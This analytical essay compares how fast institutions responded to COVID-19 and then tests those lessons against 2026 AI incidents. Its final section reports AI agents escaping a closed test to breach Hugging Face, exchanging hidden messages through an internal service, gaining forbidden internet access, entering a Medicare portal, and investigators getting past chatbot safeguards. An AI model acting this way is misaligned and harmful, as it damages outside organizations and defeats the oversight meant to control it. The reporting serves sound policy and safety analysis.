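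The CDC is a counterexample, since it made a flu test every year and still shipped a faulty coronavirus kit. The agency had people who could have helped, but its lead scientist got only some of the staff requested. CDC employees told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the scientist had pleaded for staff from other parts of the agency, some of which were trying to "keep their own teams together".

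This way of defending the explanation is a little too convenient. If machinery counts only when it turned out to be usable, the explanation fits every success and failure by definition. The distinction seems fair for the CDC, because the lead scientist listed the missing staff on 15 January, more than three weeks before anyone knew that the kit was faulty.

More institutions could have found the gaps in their plans by rehearsing. Hallett found that nobody had stress-tested Britain's plans for emergency buying. The Vaccine Taskforce, however, tested its whole supply chain in November 2020 by sending pizza boxes the size of Pfizer's containers through it, according to the witness statement to the UK inquiry by Kate Bingham, who chaired the taskforce.

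Novissi was fast with hardly any welfare system behind it, but it could use an existing voter register and mobile payment network. The Vaccine Taskforce is harder to explain, because Britain had no vaccine buyer at the start of 2020. When Bingham took over in May, officials had handed the survey of the world's vaccines to a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of them. She gave the job to people from the industry, who already knew the companies. The PPE Cell was also new and borrowed its staff, but few of them knew anything about PPE. Access to existing systems and relevant expertise seems to have mattered more than whether an organization was new.

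### Money at risk

Vaccine makers could expand their factories before their trials ended because governments agreed to bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. The British government also bore the risk on PPE, and wasted almost £10 billion. A vaccine might fail for scientific reasons, but a trial would show that before the public received a dose. With PPE, the bigger danger was that the seller would deliver late or supply unusable goods, and paying early increased that danger.

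Even with vaccines, buyers had to judge when a supplier could deliver, as well as be willing to lose money. Bingham understood that Moderna had offered to make Britain its first customer outside the United States if the government paid for all its doses immediately, with no refund if the vaccine failed. Her team turned down the large contract because Moderna was reluctant to give detailed answers about manufacturing. The team expected no meaningful supply before the middle of 2021, which she says proved correct, so signing quickly would have tied up several hundred million dollars without avoiding the wait.

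Public money was not always necessary either. Someone had to bear the risk, but a rich company could bear much of it alone. Pfizer finished first without US development funding, although it had a large US order and its partner, BioNTech, had a German grant.

### Several attempts and a way to choose

The American vaccine program had six candidates, while the country's testing depended on one kit. Until public laboratories could verify that kit, the CDC's laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients, according to the Inspector General.

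PPE buying shows that a large number of attempts can also slow things down, if offers arrive faster than officials can sort them. The British government received 25,000 offers, an average of about 240 a day with peaks of 300, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. On one day in May, 9,000 offers were waiting or under assessment, equal to more than five weeks of arrivals. Officials told the inquiry that the public appeal had "made matters worse".

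A small calculation shows how much the sorting is worth. Bingham recalls hearing in 2020 that a vaccine already in clinical trials had about a 15 percent chance of proving effective. Suppose a government has seven such candidates, and that each succeeds or fails independently:

- If it picks one at random and tests nothing, it has a 15 percent chance of a working vaccine.
- If it tests all seven at once and uses one that works, the chance is 1 − 0.85⁷, or about 68 percent.
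- If it tests candidates like these one after another, it needs 1 ÷ 0.15, or nearly seven trials on average, before the first success.

The other six candidates help only if they are tested. At-risk money gives companies more reason to run the trials and build factories at the same time. The 68 percent figure is too high because the real candidates were not independent, but the point about testing does not depend on the exact number.

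Bingham says that when she started, some expected Britain to back only Oxford, Imperial College London and Moderna. By most accounts, Imperial's vaccine never reached a large trial, and Moderna's arrived late. With only those three candidates, Britain would have had a single vaccine through the winter.

### One person in charge

Bingham accepted her post on condition that she had a clear mandate, a direct line to the prime minister and a dedicated budget. In practice, four ministers made the large spending decisions, using business cases that often ran to more than 100 pages, and Bingham says she did not have much contact with the prime minister. The arrangement she asked for may therefore not explain the taskforce's speed, even relative to the EU, which had a board of 27.

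The smaller taskforce had the advantage of being able to meet at short notice. It also knew what it was trying to get, because Bingham had circulated seven goals in June 2020. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU's board never set detailed objectives for its negotiators. In January 2021, the EU was still scoring companies' bids on their plans to start clinical trials in 2020.

Having a small group make decisions mattered most when time was very short. In July 2020, by Bingham's account, Pfizer and BioNTech warned that the American government planned to requisition all their available vaccine. Britain had 24 hours to agree on legal protection for the companies to secure its order. It met the deadline because officials had already spent weeks estimating the possible liability. The threat may have been exaggerated, since sellers often tell buyers to hurry, but a board that had to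 consult 27 governments would have struggled to answer in a day.

Having one person in charge did not guarantee a good result. Germany's health minister pushed through his open offer to buy masks against official advice, and suppliers later sued for more than €2 billion. At the CDC, one lead scientist managed the test's development, took part in every step and then also had to find the fault. Clear authority shortens the decision lag but helps much less with delivery, and it can leave one person with more work than anyone could do.

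It also raises the question of who checks the person in charge. When the National Audit Office examined Bingham's taskforce in its first months, she wrote to the office's head that the audit had obstructed and distracted the team at a crucial time. The audit probably took some hours of the team's time, but the taskforce still signed its binding contracts with Pfizer and Moderna that autumn. The auditors also found a real problem in the taskforce's unclear lines of responsibility.

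### Checking what arrives

The main difference between fast programs that ended well and fast programs that wasted money was whether the people running them could check what they were approving. HMRC could check furlough claims against payroll records, while Bounce Back lenders often had nothing comparable. Hallett notes that PPE buyers lacked even an adequate "buyer's guide" to the equipment.

A check still doesn't supply a replacement for what it finds faulty, and someone has to act on the result. American laboratories caught the CDC's faulty test kit within days, but they had no other kit to use and waited more than two weeks for permission to leave out the bad component.

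A poor check of a supplier's capacity can be worse than no check if people trust the result. The EU gave most of its first vaccine suppliers the top score for production capacity, but by the end of June 2021 AstraZeneca and Janssen had each delivered only a third of what they had agreed. The United States relied less on paperwork. Five of its six vaccine agreements let government officials work inside the manufacturers' plants, where they could see problems as they arose.

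Strict checking also takes time. The SBA estimated that the American restaurant and venue grants had very little fraud, but theaters waited about five months for theirs. The quickest checks used records that already existed, which is another reason it is hard to separate the effects of machinery and checking.

### Why money moved faster than goods

Governments can scale up spending faster than manufacturing because they can borrow billions in days, dollars are interchangeable, and banks already know how to move them. The outline agreement for the Oxford vaccine in April 2020 proposed 30 million doses for that September. By June, Bingham says, it was clear that the production process would yield much less than expected, and delivering those doses even by the end of the year looked unlikely. More money could buy extra equipment but could not make the cells grow on schedule.

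Relief payments looked faster than deliveries of supplies such as masks partly because they were held to a looser standard. Official statistics usually count a payment to a fraudster as a payment, while a mask that fails inspection does not count as delivered. Governments sent relief quickly partly because they postponed checking who was entitled to it. The self-certified programs would look slower if only correct payments were counted.

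Trustworthy information was often slower still. Anyone can send a figure or a piece of advice in seconds, but somebody has to check it against other evidence before others can rely on it. That evidence can take time to accumulate. Bingham points out that Britain's restrictions in the summer of 2020 delayed the Oxford trial's result by reducing infections, while trials in the United States moved ahead because more people there were catching the virus. Checking can also require many separate bodies to report in the same way, which American health agencies could not make the states do.

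The pattern of goods moving faster than information has important exceptions. The RECOVERY trial produced its dexamethasone result 89 days after the first patient joined, months before anyone outside a trial received an authorized British or American vaccine. Vaccine delivery also depended on information, since Moderna spent most of the year finding out whether its design worked. The pattern fits familiar goods such as ventilators better than new ones, because a new product can't safely go to the public before there is evidence for it.

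### What nine cases can support

Nine cases are too few to test five explanations properly. Even if each explanation were a simple yes or no, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine. The cases also overlap. Fraud happened inside the relief programs, and governments bought the vaccines that companies had developed.

Most of these cases are famous for being very fast or very slow. Agencies with good systems and ordinary records did not attract public inquiries, so these cases can't show how often good systems lead to a fast response. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended and can easily find a reason to discount a failed agency's systems.

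The helpful factors also tended to occur together. In her statement on vaccines, Hallett attributes Britain's success to decades of research, strong scientific infrastructure, existing networks, the taskforces, at-risk funding and an innovative regulator. Each is plausible, but Britain had all of them at once, so one cannot tell from its experience which were necessary.

The vaccines might also have failed. Bingham puts the industry's average chance of getting a vaccine from early research to market at 6 percent. Using the earlier calculation, suppose a well-run program tests seven candidates and has a 68 percent chance of success, while a badly run one backs a single candidate with a 15 percent chance. Success is then about 4.5 times as likely under the well-run program. Someone who initially thought a program was equally likely to be well or badly run should be about 82 percent sure it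 was well run after it succeeds. Success is therefore useful evidence but well short of proof, and it is weaker evidence if the candidates were likely to succeed or fail together.

The science also can't explain the difference between Britain and the EU, since both benefited from it. If the spike protein had been a poor vaccine target, the taskforce would have made the same decisions, and auditors would have spent years questioning the £914 million in upfront payments. The ventilator program, by contrast, looks extravagant partly because social distancing reduced the need for ventilators.

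Comparisons within a single institution are more convincing, because the country, the law and many of the staff stay the same. The IRS paid faster once it had a usable list, more American laboratories began testing once the FDA relaxed its rules, and NIH funded tests sooner once it dropped its usual procedure. These comparisons are still imperfect, because people learn with practice and the pressure changes. The PPE Cell, for instance, reorganized its buying in July 2020, after the worst of the shortage, so its work would probably have gone more smoothly anyway.

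## Theories of crisis response and the cross-country record

Nine cases are too few to separate five explanations, but there is other evidence. Political scientists had developed theories of how governments behave in a crisis, some of them decades before 2020. The pandemic also reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers could compare dozens of governments facing the same virus.

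### Routines, warnings and blame

The oldest of these theories comes from a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971) that governments act through organizations, which mostly follow standing procedures. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out their missile sites the way they did at home and did little to camouflage them, so American analysts recognized the sites in aerial photographs. If Allison is right, an agency will act fast where it has a procedure that fits the emergency, and otherwise it will tend to use the nearest procedure it has. The CDC used the nearest procedure when it assigned the coronavirus test to the research group that covered related diseases.

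In *The Politics of Crisis Management* (2005), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and two colleagues describe leaders' first task in a crisis as sense-making, or working out what is happening. Early signs of a crisis are ambiguous and scattered among many agencies. Even a well-equipped government will therefore respond late if its leaders misread the threat.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argued that agencies protect their reputations. The victims of a harmful drug are easy to identify, but hardly anyone can say who would have lived if the regulator had approved a good drug sooner. Regulators therefore tend to be slow, but can be expected to speed up when the public starts to blame them for delay. Carpenter had earlier found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the diseases they treated received more press coverage or had richer patient groups.

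### Capacity, flexibility and experience

Three theories that scholars applied to the pandemic as it unfolded focus on what a government is able to do. Giliberto Capano and colleagues (2020) used the concept of policy capacity, the analytical, operational and political skills and resources a government can draw on. Mariana Mazzucato and Rainer Kattel (2020) emphasized dynamic capabilities, such as the ability to learn, manage production and run digital systems, and argued that governments lose them by outsourcing too much. Christopher Ansell, Eva Sørensen and Jacob Torfing (2021) recommended "robust governance", in which organizations can expand quickly, try out prototypes and recombine the parts they already have. Togo, for example, recombined existing parts when it used its voter register to pay cash relief.

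A simpler explanation is that countries learn from earlier outbreaks, as South Korea did when it changed its testing law after MERS.

| Theory | Who should respond fast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational routines | Agencies with a procedure that fits | Agencies with a fitting procedure were no faster |
| Crisis leadership | Leaders who understand the threat early | Leaders understood the threat but still delayed |
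| Reputation | Agencies that expect blame for delay | An agency changed speed with no change in blame |
| Policy capacity | Governments with strong skills and resources | Capable governments acted later than weak ones |
| Dynamic capabilities | Governments that kept key skills in-house | Governments that outsourced heavily adapted just as fast |
| Robust governance | Organizations that can expand and recombine | Flexible organizations did no better than rigid ones |
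| Learning from outbreaks | Countries hit by SARS or MERS | Experienced countries repeated old mistakes |

### Effective governments closed schools later

Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, tested the capacity prediction on 31 European countries, and it failed. They recorded when each country announced school closures and a national lockdown, up to 1 April 2020. They measured speed mainly by the number of confirmed cases a country had at each announcement, so a higher number means a slower response. They also counted the days from the first confirmed case to each announcement.

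In one study, a country one standard deviation higher on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness had almost three times as many confirmed cases when it closed its schools. If cases double every three days, that corresponds to a delay of about five days (3 × log₂ 3 ≈ 4.8). After adjusting for national wealth, hospital beds and the date of the first case, the country with the more effective government still had about twice as many cases.

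Countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index, which rates readiness for epidemics, were slower to impose restrictions. The 2019 index reportedly ranked the United States first and Britain second. Countries with recently updated pandemic plans did not respond faster either.

Toshkov and colleagues suggest that strong governments were falsely confident, while weaker ones acted early because they knew they could not cope with a major outbreak. But they also found that countries with more hospital beds tended to act earlier, which fits this explanation poorly because governments with few beds had the most to fear. The number of intensive care units made no clear difference.

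Testing may also have distorted the comparison. A country that tests more finds a larger share of its infections, so it has more confirmed cases on the day it closes its schools. It also finds its first case sooner, so more days pass between that case and the closure. If two countries have equally large epidemics and close their schools on the same day, but one detects three times as many infections, that country will appear to have acted five days later. Calendar dates, which don't have this problem, suggest that the pattern is at least partly real. By commonly reported dates, Poland closed its schools on 12 March and Britain only after 20 March, although Britain's epidemic was further along.

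The pattern also appears outside Europe. In *COVID-19 and the state*, a study for the UN research institute UNU-WIDER, Gisselquist and Vaccaro (2021) measured how long countries took to close schools after their fifth confirmed case. States with more capacity tended to close them later (the correlation was 0.58, where 1 is perfect). Britain took 37 days and Singapore more than two months. Papua New Guinea closed its schools more than three weeks before its fifth case.

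Measuring delay from a country's own fifth case makes the countries the virus reached first look slow. If every government had closed its schools on 16 March, the one with the earliest fifth case would still have the longest delay. Papua New Guinea could respond to what was happening elsewhere, while Singapore had to decide when little was known. The correlation also doesn't adjust for wealth or other differences between countries. It is therefore weaker evidence than the European study, which accounted for the date of the first case.

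### How late action can go with fewer deaths

Capacity looks more useful when the outcome measured is deaths. Gisselquist and Vaccaro compared health outcomes in 96 countries up to 15 November 2020, before mass vaccination. Countries with more capacity had more recorded cases and deaths per person. But they also tended to be richer, to have older populations and to test more, and many were in regions that the virus hit early.

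Once Gisselquist and Vaccaro adjusted for these differences and for population density, the relationship reversed. In their fullest model, a country that scored 0.1 higher on a capacity index running from 0 to 1 had about 42 percent fewer recorded deaths per million people (1 − e^(−0.54)). The margin of error is wide, from roughly 17 to 59 percent, but a second measure of capacity gave a similar result. The public's acceptance of the state's right to rule, which they measured separately, had no clear relationship with deaths.

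A result that reverses when researchers control for other factors calls for caution, because a different choice of factors could change it again. Age clearly belongs in the model, since COVID-19 was far more dangerous for older people. Testing is harder to decide on, because it affects how many deaths a country records but is also part of what a capable state does. Weak states probably left more deaths unrecorded than strong ones, so the true benefit of state capacity may be larger than estimated.

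The European and UNU-WIDER findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. The European study measures the combined recognition and decision lags, up to the announcement of a restriction. Deaths also depend on how well the restriction works, and on testing, hospitals and income support in the following months.

After a successful lockdown begins, the total number of further infections is roughly proportional to the daily number at the start multiplied by the time that daily number takes to halve. A country that locks down at 300 infections a day and halves that rate every week will have about 3,000 more infections. One that locks down at 100 a day but takes four weeks to halve that rate will have about 4,000. The country that acted later has fewer infections after the lockdown begins, though it would have had fewer still if it had acted earlier.

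It is less certain that state capacity worked this way. Gisselquist and Vaccaro found no clear relationship between capacity and how strict a country's rules were. They suspect that capable states enforced their rules better, but their data covered only the rules governments adopted.

Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge (2024) tested that idea in *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses* by comparing all 50 American states. They inferred each state's capacity from 14 indicators, including literacy, infant mortality, murder and corruption convictions, on the assumption that every state government wants to do well on them. States with more capacity had fewer excess deaths from April to December 2020 and had vaccinated more people by 1 April 2021. The governor's party made no clear difference once they accounted for capacity.

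They also counted how many of five restrictions, such as school closures and stay-at-home orders, each state had adopted by 1 July 2020. More restrictions were associated with fewer deaths only in states with high capacity. This supports the enforcement explanation, but the statistical evidence was marginal (p = 0.07). The study did not measure speed, because a state that acted in March received the same score as one that acted in June.

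The capacity score that Auerbach and colleagues use includes poverty and infant mortality, so it may partly measure poverty instead of how well a state is governed. Poor people in bad health were more likely to die of COVID-19 even in well-run states. The result held after adjusting for state wealth and social vulnerability, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

One of their examples also looks wrong. They rank Massachusetts fifth for capacity and put its excess deaths at only 2.5 percent, compared with 13.1 percent in New York. But by commonly reported counts, about 12,000 people in Massachusetts died of COVID-19 in 2020, equal to about a fifth of the state's deaths in a normal year. If that count is right, 2.5 percent is much too low, and the other states' figures are worth checking too.

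### Trust and delay

The evidence on trust is similarly puzzling. In *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key to government pandemic responsiveness in Europe*, Besley and Dann (2023) argue that trust strengthened governments' responses because people followed the rules willingly. But Toshkov and colleagues found that countries whose people trusted one another more were much slower to close schools. A government that expects people to keep their distance voluntarily has less reason to order them to, as Sweden's government argued when it kept most schools open. In such a country, the date of a legal order may therefore make people's change in behavior look later than it was.

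### Britain's lag before the first lockdown

*Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), the UK inquiry's report on political decisions, examined what ministers in the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland knew when they delayed. Statistical studies can't show this. The report, published on 20 November 2025, judged the four governments' response "too little, too late".

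Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. All four governments knew of a worst-case scenario in which up to 80 percent of the population would be infected. Yet the Cabinet did not meet during the school holiday that month, and Johnson chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

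Officials can know about a worst case without recognizing that they must act. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* explains that officials had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. Ministers also received misleading assurances from the health department, and many people believed that Britain was well prepared. This is direct evidence of the false confidence that Toshkov and colleagues suspected, though from only one country.

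The UK's recognition lag ended by 13 March at the latest, when it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought and that hospitals could be overwhelmed. The government advised people to limit contact on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March, so the decision lag was three days for voluntary measures and ten for mandatory ones. The recognition lag was far longer, partly because tests were scarce.

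In the autumn, the decision lag was the main problem. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. In Northern Ireland, a politically divided executive imposed four weeks of restrictions when its advisers had called for six. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly, and its cases rose more gradually. By then every government knew what the virus could do, but ministers also knew the harm a lockdown caused, and the public was less united behind them.

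### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48 percent of deaths in the first wave. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics, objected that this wording conveyed too much certainty. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the inquiry that it had been trying to condense an 800-page report, and noted that the regulator did not question the inquiry's conclusions.

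Two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further, arguing that the inquiry had treated speculative modelling from Imperial College London as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) also accused the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

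The modelled 48 percent cut in infections isn't extreme for an epidemic growing that fast. If infections were doubling every three days, stopping their growth a week earlier would have cut them by about 80 percent (1 − 2^(−7/3)). A 48 percent cut corresponds to doubling every seven and a half days, so the estimate is consistent with some slowdown after the advice of 16 March.

The model may attribute too much of the later decline to the mandatory lockdown. Some statisticians have argued that infections in England were already falling before 23 March because people had changed their behavior. If so, a legal order a week earlier would have saved fewer lives than the model estimates, but earlier advice would have been more valuable, because advice would have been enough to make infections fall. The inquiry thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.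 The case against waiting until mid-March therefore doesn't depend on the figure of 23,000, which is better treated as a rough estimate.

### Which theories could have failed

The clearest prediction came from policy capacity theory, which in its simple form holds that capable governments act sooner. That prediction failed for school closures and lockdowns. There is some evidence for a narrower version, that capable governments achieve more over the following months.

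Toshkov and colleagues also made predictions in advance about political institutions, and several failed. Minority governments, coalitions with more parties and parliaments with two chambers were not clearly slower. As predicted, countries with a separate health ministry acted earlier. Those where the health or prime minister had a medical background closed schools at about a quarter as many cases as other countries, after adjusting for the other factors. Both findings are only suggestive, because the study tested almost 30 factors on two kinds of restriction, and around three of those roughly 60 tests would look significant by chance. Governments also copied one another, so the 31 countries are not independent cases.

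Organizational routines explain the CDC's mistake and the speed of payroll-based relief well, but only in hindsight. The finding on pandemic plans is a fairer test because the plans existed before the pandemic. It is evidence against the idea that a written procedure is enough, but weaker evidence about procedures that staff use every year, such as paying tax refunds.

The claim that leaders must first make sense of a crisis is hard to refute, since almost no one acts on a threat they haven't noticed. It can be tested if it means that failure to recognize the threat is the main obstacle to action. This was the main obstacle in Britain in February 2020, but not in Wales that October.

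Carpenter's theory fits two changes the FDA made. The agency relaxed its rules for laboratory tests days after the laboratories publicly appealed, and it tightened its rules for antibody tests after poor ones reached the market. But an agency that cared only about good evidence might have made the same changes, because the FDA faced blame and received new evidence at the same time. A better test would be a case in which the press attacked a regulator for delay while the evidence still favored waiting.

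Governments that had been through an earlier outbreak did not reliably respond faster. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, but by commonly reported figures Canada threw away about two million expired masks in 2019 without replacing them. Singapore, which also had SARS, relied on testing and contact tracing and kept its schools open for weeks. Past outbreaks seem to help when a country changes its laws, stocks or staff afterwards, and those changes need not lead to early lockdowns.

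Dynamic capabilities and robust governance are the hardest theories to judge. Both are partly advice about how governments should work, and scholars applied them to the pandemic after it had begun. They can also explain the same event in different ways. The success of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, for example, could count as proof that a government can adapt, or as evidence that it can hire skills from industry when it needs them. To test either theory, researchers would have to rate governments on these qualities before an emergency and then compare the ratings with how fast each one responded.

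## What the COVID-19 record predicts about response speed in an AI crisis

The record of 2020 is more useful if it yields predictions that later events could refute, because an explanation fitted to past events is easy to defend. Two incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) offer a first check. In July 2026 AI systems belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got out of a closed test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two months later Australia's government learned that another OpenAI system had entered a statistics website of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Neither incident was a disaster, but companies, regulators and ministers had to react, and most of the dates are public.

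An AI crisis could take several forms. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, considers three threats to American national security: a system that escapes its developers' control, a foreign power that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. A sudden collapse in employment would be another form of crisis.

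### Six predictions

In 2020 institutions were usually fast when they could use existing systems, act on their own authority and check results against records they already held. Relief money should therefore move quickly in an AI crisis too. The CARES Act took eight days to pass, and the first payments followed 19 days later.

That prediction depends on a clear starting date. Governments closed businesses themselves in March 2020, so the cause of lost income was clear, whereas job losses from AI could build up over years while economists argued about the cause. The prediction also depends on banks continuing to work. The virus did not damage payment systems, but an AI cyberattack might. On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general said she had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over an apparent intrusion into banks by AI agents, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона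 разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. An **AI agent** is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks on its own, for example by running code or searching the web.

AI companies should also be able to pause their own systems within days, because they need nobody else's consent and no new equipment. US agencies were similarly quick to recommend pausing Janssen's vaccine.

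Measuring the danger will probably take much longer in an AI crisis than it did during COVID-19. A laboratory can check a coronavirus test by running it on purified water, which should test negative. Tests for dangerous AI models have no equally simple control, and companies keep changing their models while outsiders test them. Companies will probably also be slow to report incidents to governments unless the law sets a deadline and names a recipient. The CDC quickly told the FDA about its faulty test kits, but the FDA had authorized the kits and was the obvious agency to tell.

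Technical guidance will probably be slow in an AI crisis because it needs evidence and agreement. WHO took more than four months to go from its first mask advice to recommending masks for the public. A new agency can move quickly if, like the Vaccine Taskforce, it mainly spends money and can hire specialists. A regulator that needs a new law and powers over companies will probably take longer.

| Response | Prediction | What would refute it |
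|---|---|---|
| Relief money | Law within a month of a sudden loss of income, first payments within two more | No payments after three months, although records and banks are working |
| Pauses by AI companies | Within a week of confirming a serious incident | A company continues the same work for weeks, or stops only under government orders |
| Measuring the danger | Months | Outside testers routinely reach a reliable verdict on a new model within two weeks |
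| Reports to government | Weeks or months where no legal deadline applies | Most reports arrive within days without one |
| Technical guidance | More than three months | An official body issues specific guidance within a month and does not have to reverse it |
| New regulators | More than a year from the decision to the first enforcement | A regulator that needed a new law enforces it within a year |

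The thresholds are judgment calls. Anyone who sets them in late 2026 knows how that year's incidents went, so a match with those incidents is weak support. No one yet knows whether the predictions about relief money and new regulators will hold, so they are better tests.

### The lags in 2026

The table gives the main intervals. The Medicare access happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia, so OpenAI told the government 84 days later by the US date and 83 days later by the Australian date.

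| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: start of main attack to OpenAI's attribution | 11 to 20 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face: attribution to public disclosure | 20 to 21 July | 1 |
| Hugging Face: attribution to independent report | 20 July to 26 August | 37 |
| Medicare: access to OpenAI's internal record | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | At most 55 |
| Medicare: internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
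| Medicare: email to prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| September incident: detection to pause | 20 September | 0 |
| September incident: pause to resumption | 20 September to 1 October | 11 |
| California: OpenAI's disclosure to lawsuit | 21 July to 16 November | 118 |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. A security alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and staff linked the attack to the company's own agents the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

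The recognition lag was nine days by this count, but about eight weeks if counted from late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident after agents had overloaded an internal service. They repaired the service and testing resumed. The leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been using the service to exchange messages, although another team had seen some of this activity. The FDA had been similarly out of touch with the laboratories using the CDC's kit.

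OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it used on many of its training runs, but, as with the CDC's influenza laboratory, the people running the project did not use what already existed. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is the company's own and was made with hindsight.

OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day the alert came, and it publicly admitted its role two days later. But the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for six days, so acting quickly mainly protected OpenAI's own network, which agents were still breaking into.

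The training pause is harder to time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The announcement came 29 days after the attribution, but this doesn't measure how long OpenAI took to decide, because it had stopped some other work immediately after the incident and did not say when the two weeks began. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

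### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the Medicare statistics website and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which make it possible to distinguish the separate delays.

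OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training runs. Up to 55 of the 84 days therefore passed before OpenAI identified the incident. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own systems, whereas neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the access in June. That probably explains much of the difference between nine days and 55.

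The decision to tell Australia took at least another 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

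The Australian government then lost more time. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia already had the right institutions, but the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

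Both incidents support the prediction that reports to government will be slow without a deadline. They may make reporting look faster than it usually is. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The dates of most of those incidents and notices are not public.

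### Pauses that companies chose

The September pause is the clearest example of a fast decision. OpenAI noticed on 20 September that a research model had gained limited internet access, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the restart on 1 October, so the 11-day pause began on the day OpenAI found the problem.

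Anthropic, a rival American company, also paused some of its work after its models took unauthorized actions in tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had resumed most of that work.

These pauses support the prediction, but only for short interruptions of a company's own research. None lasted long enough to give competitors much of an advantage. A company would find it harder to withdraw a model its customers depend on, or to stop all training for six months while its rivals carried on.

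The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training, but didn't announce this until 23 October, 22 days later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this. In 2020 a vaccine company could stop its own trial, but it needed a regulator's permission to sell the vaccine.

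### Measuring the danger

The evidence on measurement is mixed. OpenAI judged on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its own rules, and confirmed this 25 days later, on 1 September. It required stricter monitoring before it had the final answer. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident took 37 days, which is very fast for an outside investigation. But it covered one incident at one company, and outsiders can reconstruct such an incident only if the company shares its records.

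A government test took much longer. In spring 2026 GAO, the auditor that had examined Operation Warp Speed, secretly tested four widely used chatbots. It got around their safeguards, and each chatbot supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators needed less than 12 hours of testing per chatbot, but the public did not see the report until 18 November. Most of the delay must therefore have come from work other than testing, such as verifying the attack plans and reviewing the report.

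By then OpenAI could reply that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistically significant results. The prediction should therefore be narrowed to say that a company can assess its own model in weeks, while an independent public assessment can take so long that the company has already changed the product it describes.

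### Regulators, courts and a new Australian agency

On 29 September the leaders of several technology companies signed an accord on AI at the White House. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) pointed out that the accord relied on self-regulation, and it reportedly has no legal force. Voluntary promises don't need a vote in Congress, so the signing date is little guide to how soon anyone will be safer.

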